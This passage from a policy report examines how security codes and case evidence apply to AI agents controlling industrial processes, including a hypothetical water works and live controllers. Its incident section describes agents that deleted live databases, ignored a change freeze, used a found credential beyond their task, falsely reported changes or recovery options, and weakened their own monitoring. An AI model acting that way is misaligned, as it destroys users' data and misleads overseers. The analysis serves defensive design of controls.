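| Asset management (A3.a) | Achievable | Achievable, though the works can't inspect the model |
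| Identity and access (B2.a to B2.d) | Achievable if sub-agents have no accounts | Harder, because the vendor's computers need independent assurance |
| Secure by design (B4.a) | Probably achieved | Arguable |
| Secure configuration (B4.b) | Probably only partially achieved | Partially achieved at best |
| Understanding normal behaviour (C1.f) | Depends on what "behaviour" covers | The same, with less evidence |

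For asset management, the NCSC asks operators to list everything relevant, including data as well as systems, "at a suitable level of detail". The list could therefore include an AI agent's prompt and saved notes, but an assessor might also accept a single entry for the whole agent.

The works is more likely to fail because of staffing. Perhaps only the engineer who wrote the prompt knows why it contains a particular sentence about river turbidity. An operator normally fails the outcome if one or two people hold critical knowledge and there is no succession plan. The works could deal with this by having a second engineer maintain and test the prompt for a month.

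The principle on identity and access covers "automated functions" as well as human users, so the agent needs its own identity and the minimum access for its job. To be rated "achieved", the works must review its list of authorised users and systems at least every six months. If the agent created a sub-agent with a new account every five minutes, the list would gain more than 52,000 entries between six-monthly reviews, whereas sub-agents without credentials would add none.

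A hosted agent also has to meet the outcome on devices. The works would have to either obtain independent assurance of the vendor's equipment or restrict connections to equipment dedicated to supporting its systems. A shared data centre could perhaps provide the assurance, but it is unlikely to be dedicated to one water company.

### An outcome that needs no ticket for each action

The works can make its strongest case under "secure by design". The gate enforces the limits on the agent's 288 daily adjustments, so the works can satisfy the indicator on restrictions without raising a change ticket for any of them. As evidence, it could show the assessor the gate's rules, test results and log of blocked commands.

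It would also need to meet the other five indicators in the column. Two require separate security zones and simple data flows, which are easier to achieve when the agent runs on site. Another requires protection against attacks hidden in the content of incoming data. Reducing the weather forecast to numbers would provide much of that protection. Systems must also be easy to recover, so the works should demonstrate its fallback setpoints. The remaining indicator is that people with appropriate expertise designed the systems.

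A hosted agent is more likely to pass an assessment under the UK framework than under Singapore's Code, because the NCSC doesn't require a one-way link. The assessor would still have to decide whether the gate's brief connections, described earlier, are safe enough.

This freedom covers the agent's adjustments but not changes to the gate. Under secure configuration, the works must "closely and effectively manage changes" and document its configurations. Anyone widening the chlorine range to 0.80 would still need approval, which the works could record on a ticket or in some other way.

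### An outcome the agent would probably fail

Replication is the hard part for an LLM. Suppose an assessor picks a day in March and asks the works to rerun that day's decisions with the same readings, prompt and notes. If the model gives the same answer 99% of the time, about three of the 288 decisions will differ. Reducing the model's randomness would help but may not remove every difference. If the agent is hosted, the vendor may have withdrawn the March model by then.

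The requirement makes incidents easier to investigate. After a day of under-treated water, for example, investigators would want to rerun the agent with a corrected sensor reading to see whether it would have chosen a safe dose. They would learn much less if its choice varied between runs.

The works could argue that "replicated" means being able to reconstruct a decision from records, and produce every input, saved note and command. That is a generous reading, since explaining a decision isn't the same as repeating it. It could instead argue that the gate compensates for the agent because the gate's decisions are perfectly repeatable. As with the evidence for NIS2, this is convincing only if every dose the gate allows is always safe.

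A small learned controller with frozen parameters would do better. It would always give the same command for the same readings, provided the works keeps the old version. The works' engineers might still struggle to show that the controller's operation is "well understood" in conditions missing from the training data.

If the assessor rejects both arguments, the works can still get "partially achieved", one grade below "achieved", because that column has no indicator on automated decisions. Whether the lower grade matters to the regulator depends on the profile.

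### Monitoring an agent that changes

The NCSC expects operators to understand normal behaviour, such as which systems should communicate with each other and when, well enough to find intruders effectively by searching for abnormalities. The agent is easy to monitor by that standard because its account and permitted commands stay the same.

But an assessor might also ask what doses the agent normally chooses. A new model could suddenly change those doses, and NCSC wants operators to keep their list of suspicious abnormalities up to date as systems change. If the works replaced the model in June and was still using the dosing pattern from May in August, the assessor could conclude that the works no longer understood the agent's normal behaviour, and the works would normally fail the outcome on that finding alone.

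An operator also fails a separate outcome, on assurance, if it assumes its security is effective "because there have been no known problems to date". A year without a bad dose is encouraging, but the works would still need to run tests, and it couldn't accept the vendor's claims without checking them.

### Flexibility and the assessor's judgement

The framework's focus on outcomes suits new technology. NCSC could cover the gate with one sentence about restrictions, and that sentence applies to an LLM, a small learned controller or a system nobody has built yet.

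The drawback is that the result depends heavily on the assessor. A network security specialist may not know whether 0.40 milligrams per litre is safe at the far end of the town, and a water chemist may not know that an LLM can follow an instruction hidden in a forecast. Because "replicated" can be read in at least two ways, two competent assessors could also give the same agent different grades.

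GovAssure gives some idea of how assessment works in practice. Under UK Government Security's *GovAssure detailed contributing outcome summary guidance*, government bodies write up to 1,500 words on each outcome, or up to 61,500 words for all 41. A reviewer uses these summaries and may upgrade or downgrade the body's own verdict. This is a useful check on generous self-assessment, but a well-written summary could also earn a weak system a better verdict. GovAssure reviewers assess government bodies, so their experience may not apply to a water works.

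Regulators could reduce the inconsistency while keeping the outcomes. The NCSC allows them to add sector-specific interpretations or extra outcomes. A water regulator could explain in a page what it means by replicating a dosing decision, and require restrictions on automated control at every level of its profile. This seems better than a long national checklist, because the regulator already employs people who understand water.

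### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would amend the 2018 regulations behind the framework (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The government introduced the bill in November 2025, and it is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Compliance Hub (2026) expects royal assent in late 2026 but little practical effect until around 2028, because much of the detail will come in secondary legislation.

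Regulated organisations would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The bill would also extend reporting to significant incidents that affect the security of systems without immediately disrupting a service. An incident in which the agent used a stolen password to switch off an alarm, and an operator noticed in time, could well qualify. A day of underdosing by an agent on secure computers would less clearly qualify.

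Managed service providers, data centre operators and some digital providers would have to notify any customers probably harmed by an incident. This could help a works that uses a hosted agent, if the vendor falls into one of those groups. But the duty would begin only after the vendor had filed its full report. If the vendor took the whole 72 hours to file, the agent could make 864 adjustments before the works heard anything, so the contract should require an earlier warning.

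The government began to address AI agents late in the bill's passage. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) warns of serious incidents in which agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". The minister promised a specialist team for major incidents involving agentic AI and said the government would consider using the bill to protect essential services better. A week later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

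In a critical comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the new clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such a power could let the government examine the one part of a hosted agent that neither the works nor its assessor can. It would be most useful after an incident, but it wouldn't give the works advance notice of a new model.

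## AI controllers already used in live plants

Companies have let machine-learning controllers run real equipment since at least 2018. The best-documented case in the chemical industry is a controller from Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, which has adjusted two valves on a distillation column since 2022. Its record is a good argument for giving software narrow authority within fixed limits, but much weaker evidence about an LLM agent that chooses its own tools.

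### Two valves on a distillation column

The column is in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a plant that belonged to JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. It separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Waste heat from elsewhere in the plant supplies some of the column's heat, and steam supplies the rest.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in a column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset the balance, and conventional automation hadn't solved the problem.

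Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually favours the actions that score well. The software trained on a simulator of the plant. It needed only about 30 trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president.

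The controller sets the valve openings directly, so it is one layer closer to the process than the water works' agent, which only changes setpoints. But it can move only those two valves, and it reads only process measurements such as temperatures and flows.

### Tests before the trial

The project ran from August 2020 to February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the team tested the trained model on past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then on live data. The team also asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with the model's commands. If engineers found its behaviour hard to explain, they trained the model further.

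Operators then spent six months reviewing the AI's recommendations and typing the ones they accepted into the control system. The system was at this advisory stage in March 2021, according to a case description from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency. The designers had limited its output to the equipment's safe operating range, set a minimum accuracy and planned to test it on a year of real plant data. These requirements are close to the behavioural specification the water works would need before it could treat a new model as a replacement in kind.

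Yokogawa also checked the model against government guidelines, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023). These were probably the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021). A plant following them first states what the whole system must achieve, then what the AI must output, and then how much evidence it needs about the data and training. The method is sensible, but one person from Yokogawa and one from the plant had sat on the committee that drew up the guidelines. Their knowledge presumably improved the text, but it also means the people behind the project helped set the standard for it.

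### The 35-day trial and the years since

The AI ran the two valves alone for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No operator took over, and all the product met its specification. The trial exceeded the 30-day minimum the companies had set for success, and ended because the plant was due to shut down for maintenance. At their old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have made 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time.

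Operators could stop the AI at any time, but some were reluctant to do so on their own. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop it, because they were nervous about it moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Nothing went wrong, but an operator who feels they need permission is a slower safeguard than the one assumed in the design, especially during a trial measured in uninterrupted days.

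According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." The plant also had safeguards that didn't depend on the operators' nerve. Fixed rules limited what the AI could do, and the existing alarms, interlocks and safety instrumented system stayed in place.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after running it for almost another year while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller cut steam use and CO2 emissions by 40% compared with manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, so the percentage saving for the whole plant must be smaller. In the 2026 talk, Sakura said the controller had been in use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

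All of this comes from the vendor or its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The steam figure is also a before-and-after comparison. Alternating days of AI and manual control would have helped rule out other causes. The claim of four years in routine use is more convincing, because a plant would be unlikely to keep a controller that regularly spoiled its product.

The AI's long success may have made the fallback, manual control, less reliable. Conventional automation never controlled these valves, so if the plant stops the AI, someone presumably has to go back to adjusting them by hand every 15 minutes. Operators who joined after 2022 may have had little practice at this.

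### How often the model changed

Yokogawa's accounts don't quite agree on how often the model has changed. In 2023 the company reported that the same model had stayed in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. *From Automation to Autonomy*, a set of Yokogawa slides (Chai, 2026), claims three years of full operation with no model changes or tuning. But Yokogawa's customer story describes a new, more stable version that went into use in April 2022, just after the maintenance shutdown, and staff interviewed for the story were already building another.

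These accounts are compatible if the count of zero starts after April 2022. Chai also says the model "learned new process dynamics" after a plant modification. That would be odd if nobody had changed the model, but it may only mean that the model handled the modification. An inventory of each model's version number and installation date would quickly settle whether the model was changed, which an investigator would otherwise have to work out from press releases.

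Most likely, the model stays frozen until engineers install a new version, and they keep the old one in case they need to go back to it. Any of the codes could accommodate this arrangement. A plant can easily review one or two new models a year, and the tests at Yokkaichi resemble the review that OSHA expects for a revised computer program.

Yokogawa has since installed several coordinated controllers of the same type at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control the removal of acid gases (Yokogawa, 2025). In early results, the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, but the companies were still evaluating the system when they announced it in October 2025. Yokogawa calls these controllers "AI agents", but they are learned controllers trained for one process, not LLMs.

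### Cooling Google's data centres

Google also moved from AI advice to direct AI control of cooling in its data centres. From 2016 an AI system recommended cooling settings, but operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes, a model in the cloud reads thousands of sensors, predicts how possible actions would affect energy use, and sends back the most efficient action that satisfies its safety limits. The local control system checks that action against its own limits before carrying it out.

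The local check does the same job as the gate at the water works. Google had seven other safeguards, including a human override and an automatic return to a neutral state if the AI broke a limit. The model also discarded low-confidence actions. If staff switched the AI off, the site's ordinary rules controlled the cooling, which is a stronger fallback than returning two valves to manual control.

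Cooling became 12% more efficient when direct control began, and nine months later the improvement was about 30%. Google attributed the increase to more training data, so the model presumably changed repeatedly after its first approval. Gamble and Gao don't explain how Google approved new versions.

A plant covered by Singapore's clause 10.2.1 could not use Google's design, because its commands come from the cloud. The design was easier for Google to justify than it would be for the water works, because Google controlled both the model and the data centre, and no outside vendor could suddenly replace the model.

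That account is eight years old, and Google may run something different now. Other companies seem to have made limited progress. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still at an early stage. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites one production site that cut its energy use by 14 to 21% with a controller trained on recorded data.

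Some recent evidence also supports checking commands separately. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews a result in which researchers first trained a controller to imitate existing practice, then corrected its unsafe actions before they took effect. This prevented far more overheating than relying on penalties in the training score.

### A controller that retrained every day

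The most detailed account of an adaptive controller is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane. In two commercial buildings, their system controlled 12 settings on each cooling plant, including temperature setpoints and which equipment to run. It made a decision every five minutes and retrained every day on the data collected so far.

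Several neural networks predicted the effects of up to 100,000 possible actions. The system kept an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction for a measurement such as a water temperature, σ is how much the networks disagree, α sets the degree of caution, and u is the upper limit. Suppose the limit is 10°C, the average prediction is 9.5, the disagreement is 0.4 and α is 2. The sum is 10.3, so the system rejects the action even though its average prediction is within the limit.

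It usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a penalty for uncertainty. Sometimes it favoured uncertain actions instead, to learn from them. That may be acceptable for office cooling, but a water works should not let an agent experiment with chlorine unless every permitted dose is safe.

The researchers measured savings by alternating days between the AI and Trane's ordinary controller for three months at each site. They compared hours with similar weather and demand, and found savings of about 9% and 13% at the two sites. This comparison is better than the one at Yokkaichi but covers a much shorter period. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the evidence comes from two field experiments, not a broad or lasting rollout.

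At first, the networks predicted energy use well, but their predictions hardly changed with the actions they were supposed to evaluate. The old controller had nearly always taken the same actions, so its records contained little about the effects of other actions. The water works' plan to test each new model on 200 recorded days would have the same weakness. A replay could show that a new model requests 0.45 milligrams per litre of chlorine on a day when the old one requested 0.55, but only a simulator or a live trial could show how the lower dose would affect the water.

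The researchers responded by testing whether the model had learned a few dozen known relationships, such as that running too many chillers at low demand wastes energy. The combined score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. Automated testing like this makes daily retraining manageable, and it could form part of a planned change under the EU AI Act. The UK's indicator on replicating decisions would be harder to meet, because the operator would need to keep about 90 models from a three-month trial and the random numbers used for each experimental action.

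All four kinds of change occurred in the buildings, but the accounts of the other two systems are less complete. The table is an interpretation of those accounts.

| System | What stayed fixed | What could adapt | Changes that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | The two valves it could move, the plant's interlocks and probably the model between versions | The model, when engineers replaced it | Valve moves, at least one new model, a move from advice to direct control and a new connection to the control system |
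| Google's data centres | The cooling task and the local check on commands | The model, as training data grew | Cooling adjustments, probably new models, a move from advice to direct control and a link for commands from the cloud |
| Two commercial buildings | The cooling task and the five-minute cycle | The model, every day | Setpoint moves, relaxed limits, retrained models and a new route for outside commands |

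During the trials, engineers in the buildings also made several changes to the software that turned the AI's choices into equipment commands. A review that covered only new models would have missed those changes.

### Language-model agents

LLM agents have a much shorter record in process control. The best live evidence so far is Joo and Kim's air-drying trial, in which the agents acted without approval for each command. The trial had two failures in 14 runs, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 43%, even assuming the runs were independent.

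Only 36 commands in the whole study got past the fixed checks. At their old pace, the operators at Yokkaichi would have made that many rounds of adjustments to the column in nine hours. The agents also falsely reported changes, which a controller whose only output is two valve positions can't do.

Tian and colleagues tested a flood-control agent under more severe conditions, but only in simulation. Its success there doesn't show how it would handle faults the simulator left out, such as a stuck pump or a failed sensor.

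*LC-Opt* (2025) is also simulation only. It provides a benchmark for comparing reinforcement learning and LLM-based methods for liquid cooling in data centres, and proposes a path to live use. Developers would train a controller and its safety limits in simulation, test it with real hardware, and then run it in "shadow mode" at a live site, where it would log its decisions without carrying them out. After that, the controller would gradually take control.

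Shadow mode is safe because the controller's commands are not carried out, but it therefore can't show how the plant would respond to them. The six months at Yokkaichi tested more, because operators entered the recommendations they accepted and the column responded. A water works would benefit from using both stages, starting with shadow mode.

### Why narrow success doesn't transfer to a general agent

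Chai presents the Yokkaichi column as a case study and later predicts that the future of automation is agentic AI. The column is weak evidence for that prediction.

Its controller has a small set of possible actions. If each of the two valves has 100 positions, there are 10,000 combinations, and engineers can simulate all of them under many plant conditions. An agent that chooses among 20 tools for ten steps has about ten trillion possible sequences, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool.

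The Yokkaichi controller also differs from an agent in its inputs. A false temperature reading could mislead it, but nobody can give it instructions by hiding text in a weather forecast. Its designers knew which physical hazards it could cause, and existing interlocks were there to prevent them. An interlock that keeps a column from overheating would not stop an agent from deleting configuration backups, and agents with broad access have already done comparable damage elsewhere.

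Part of the evidence applies to the water works' LLM agent because the gate accepts only two numbers from it. The Yokkaichi and Google cases show that a plant can let software adjust equipment without approving each change if separate controls limit the result. This supports the gate and the fallback, but it doesn't establish that an LLM will choose a good dose after a storm, or support giving the same agent a second tool that can edit alarms.

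The published cases are probably also a favourable sample, because vendors have more reason to publicise a controller that saves 40% of the steam than one that a customer switched off after a month. Even for narrow controllers, these cases show that success is possible but not how often it happens.

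## Harmful changes made by agents in live systems

Vendors publicise their successful controllers, but the best evidence of agent failures comes from software companies. In three well-documented incidents, an agent with working credentials deleted part of a live system without an attacker's help. The incidents affected a Replit customer in July 2025, Amazon in December 2025 and the start-up PocketOS in April 2026.

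### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit sells a platform on which people describe the software they want and an AI agent writes it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an app on the platform. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records on executives and almost as many company profiles.

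Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to show every proposed change before making it. Both safeguards were only written instructions, and the agent could write to the live data throughout because the test and live versions of the app shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised. SaaStr adds that Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze.

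The agent ran destructive commands when some database queries returned no results. It later wrote that it had "panicked". That explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because an LLM can produce a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not it is true.

The agent also told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work. Lemkin recovered the data manually anyway (Fortune, 2025). If Lemkin had believed the agent, a temporary loss could have become permanent. A plant would therefore be wise to take its recovery steps from a written procedure rather than from the agent that caused the problem.

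Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate test and live databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database, although it can usually read a copy. Changes to the structure of the test database still reach the live one when the user approves them and publishes a new version. The publishing screen flags changes that could remove data, but a user who approves them out of habit could still lose data.

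### Amazon's dispute over the cause

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in mid-December 2025 that became public two months later. According to GeekWire's summary of the original Financial Times report, which cited four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without human intervention.

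The exact instruction isn't public. The software company Docker says Kiro had the same permissions as a human operator, but not the colleague who would normally ask whether the operator was sure.

Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

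The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to. Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times had already included Amazon's "user error" defence. Either a role with narrower permissions or a less drastic repair by Kiro would have prevented the deletion. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to emphasise the role, but the misconfiguration it describes would be a fault whatever tool exposed it.

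Among other safeguards, Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that a second person's approval wasn't always required before. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't make clear whether this meant access for an agent. This matters because a colleague who approves an agent's access once provides much less protection than one who approves each deletion.

A similar dispute followed in March. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that an internal Amazon document cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. If companies can classify the same event as either an agent's mistake or a user's, counts of agent failures will depend heavily on who classifies the events.

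### PocketOS and a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder gave a routine task to Cursor, an AI coding tool running Anthropic's Claude, in a staging environment (a practice copy of the live system). According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, the agent found that a credential didn't match. It searched for a fix without asking for help and found an API token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database, and the whole sequence took nine seconds.

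*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The token had the widest access Railway offers, although the task needed far less. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, but the same command sent by software, as the agent's was, took effect immediately.

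The command also made the volume's backups seem to be gone. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS was down for 30 hours. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to every route and also delays deleting the backups.

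Railway's computers accepted the token as valid, but nobody had given it to the agent for this task. This is the closest real case to the hypothetical waterworks agent that finds an engineer's password. Legal definitions of an incident differ in how they treat that hypothetical.

In a later case, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its count also doesn't give a failure rate, because the number of agents companies were running is unknown.

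### Which ordinary controls would have helped

The verdicts below are interpretations of the published accounts.

| Control | Replit | Amazon | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live systems | Would have prevented it | Unclear | Existed, but the token bypassed it |
| Least privilege | Would have prevented it, once the databases were separate | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it |
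| Second approver | Would have helped if the platform enforced it | Would probably have helped | Would have helped if Railway enforced it |
| Tested backups | Would have made recovery quicker | Might have shortened the outage | Would have made recovery quicker |

Least privilege, which limits an account to what its task requires, has the best record of preventing harmful changes by agents. If PocketOS's token had worked only in staging, the agent could have found it without harming customers.

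Separating test and live systems is less reliable when it depends on the agent telling them apart. A test environment is properly separate only if nothing inside it can log in to the live system. Nolan describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, who was using an AI coding tool when a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. It erased the live website, including a database with years of course data, which Grigorev later restored with help from AWS.

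A second approver helps only if the system waits for the approval and the approver reads the command. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had come to rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Railway's delay avoids part of this problem because staff have two days to notice a bad deletion and don't have to approve each deletion.

Backups often determine how much damage a mistake does, though they don't prevent it. According to Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, and the backups saved only part of the data. A trial restore is the only dependable way to discover such a gap beforehand. At PocketOS, deleting a spare volume and then trying to restore it would have shown that a volume's backups disappeared from view when the volume was deleted.

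### Old access-control failures or something new?

Amazon considers these ordinary access-control failures. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, similarly blames such disasters on the tools rather than the agents. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database software and benefits if companies buy better tools. Still, the repairs support this view. Replit separated its databases, Amazon required peer review and Railway delayed deletions, and all three measures would work equally well against a careless engineer.

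Security codes already include much of this, such as minimum access in the UK framework and tests before high-impact changes in NERC's CIP-010. The codes didn't bind the software companies in these incidents, so the incidents don't show that the codes failed.

The opposing view is that agents fail in a new way because they act quickly on their own reading of an instruction. Abdelwahab argues that an agent's interpretation of its task can drift, and that nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete anything. An agent may also continue after a mistake, when a person would stop and ask for help. Gizmodo accepts Amazon's point that a person could have made the same error at AWS, but replies that an agent made it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their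 own monitoring* (2026).

Imagining a competent human contractor in the agent's place is one way to compare the two views. At Amazon, a contractor with the same broad role might well have rebuilt a faulty environment, so Amazon's explanation is fairly convincing. At SaaStr, a contractor warned eleven times would probably have left the database alone. At PocketOS, most contractors who hit a login problem in staging would have asked for the right password before trying one from an unrelated file.

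The Replit and PocketOS cases support the idea that something has changed, mainly that informal controls now protect companies less. Many workplaces have a password in an old file or an account with too much access, and avoid harm because staff know what they aren't supposed to touch. An agent may not know this, and it can search the files and act before anyone notices. The remedy is still mostly to remove exposed passwords and limit access, but companies can no longer safely put it off.

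The evidence doesn't establish that agents make these mistakes more often than people do. Engineers accidentally deleted live databases long before agents existed, and journalists are more likely to cover a deletion when an AI did it. Nolan cites a study by the code-review company CodeRabbit, which found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code across 470 proposed changes. The study didn't examine what agents do with access to a live system.

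### What the cases suggest about OT

News reports up to December 2026 don't appear to include a case in which an operator's own agent damaged a plant. This is weak evidence that agents are safe, because few plants have let LLM agents control anything, and some codes might not require operators to report an agent's non-malicious errors.

The nearest recent evidence from OT comes from a test of attacks. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen had AI models attack an isolated OT laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when blocked. In one run, they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. These models were trying to break in, so the test doesn't show that a maintenance agent would do the same, but it suggests that unfamiliar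 industrial equipment wouldn't be much of an obstacle to an agent that had misread its task.

Failures in IT are therefore indirect evidence about OT, where the risks are lower in some ways and higher in others. The dosing agent at the imaginary water works is safer than the agents in these incidents, because the gate accepts only two numbers from it and has no command for deleting anything. But a works can't recall under-treated water, whereas Railway could recover the deleted data within days. A 48-hour delay suits deletions, which are rarely urgent, but would be useless for a chlorine correction needed the same afternoon.

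Rebuilding is also riskier in a plant than in a cloud service. The research agent that Pogorelec describes decides whether to reboot a live process, a choice similar to Kiro's decision to delete and recreate an environment. A cloud service can return to its previous state, but stopping a pump may leave pressure or chemistry that operators have to correct before they can restart it.

A similar accident may be most likely to start on an engineer's laptop. Suppose a contractor asks a coding agent to revise the pump controller's program on a test bench, and the laptop also holds a password for the live plant. If the test login fails and the agent tries the live password, it could send an unfinished program to the real controller without passing through the gate. The works could prevent this by keeping live credentials off that laptop and leaving the controller's physical key in the "Run" position.

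## Proposed revisions to the codes

Several bodies are drafting rules or advice that could change how the codes treat agents. As of early December 2026, none of these drafts would bind a water company that runs an agent. Some concern agents that operators run, some concern attackers who use AI, and others concern basic weaknesses such as default passwords.

### NIST's work on agents

NIST's most detailed plan is for control overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to specific types of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets of cybersecurity controls, control enhancements, and supplemental guidance". For instance, an overlay could specify that the catalogue's rule on approving configuration changes also covers changes to an agent's prompt.

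NIST plans five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI from January 2026, but no draft for agents. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 directs federal agencies to write that instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Operators looking for the drafts should therefore search for "SI agents".

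The overlays would cover model weights and configuration settings, which are awkward to classify under NERC's current standards. But NIST intends them to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, so an overlay could help stop an intruder from rewriting the dosing agent's prompt but probably wouldn't help engineers decide whether the agent doses well. Federal agencies have to use the SP 800-53 catalogue, so they are the most likely to adopt the overlays. A private utility would need to follow them only if a contract or a regulator required it.

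NIST is also working on how to identify agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asks industry what metadata is essential for an agent and how agents differ from other software. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that NIST plans a demonstration project. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project doesn't aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources. It is unclear whether it would cover an agent hosted by a vendor under contract.

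This work may feed into the voluntary guidelines planned under NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which are meant to inform standards that industry writes. No consensus standards for agents existed when the initiative began in February, according to Schlenoff's slides for a standards summit.

The NIST proposal most relevant to a water works is a planned profile for AI in critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, list what such systems need, including "deterministic behavior, explainability, graceful degradation, and fail-safe operation". Graceful degradation means getting worse gradually instead of failing all at once. Their examples include AI whose operators watch for conditions under which engineers have not verified it.

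NIST's profile is still a concept note, and it would be voluntary. An LLM would have difficulty meeting a requirement for "deterministic behavior", though the works' gate would not. The profile would be much more useful to operators if NIST stated whether the agent itself must be deterministic or only the system that limits it.

### Industrial standards

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. The standards are voluntary and bind an operator only when a contract or regulator requires them. The International Society of Automation, which helps develop the series, argued in a position paper that these existing standards have a key role in securing industrial AI (ISA, 2025).

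*IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026) lists eleven parts of the series that are being written or revised, none with AI in its title. Belliardi is secretary of the IEC committee responsible for the series, but the paper gives personal opinions. The committee is also developing a separate series, IEC 63718, on industrial agents. Part 1, on fundamentals, is in progress, and four more parts are in preparation. None of the five is specifically about security, although Belliardi wants security and safety considered from the start.

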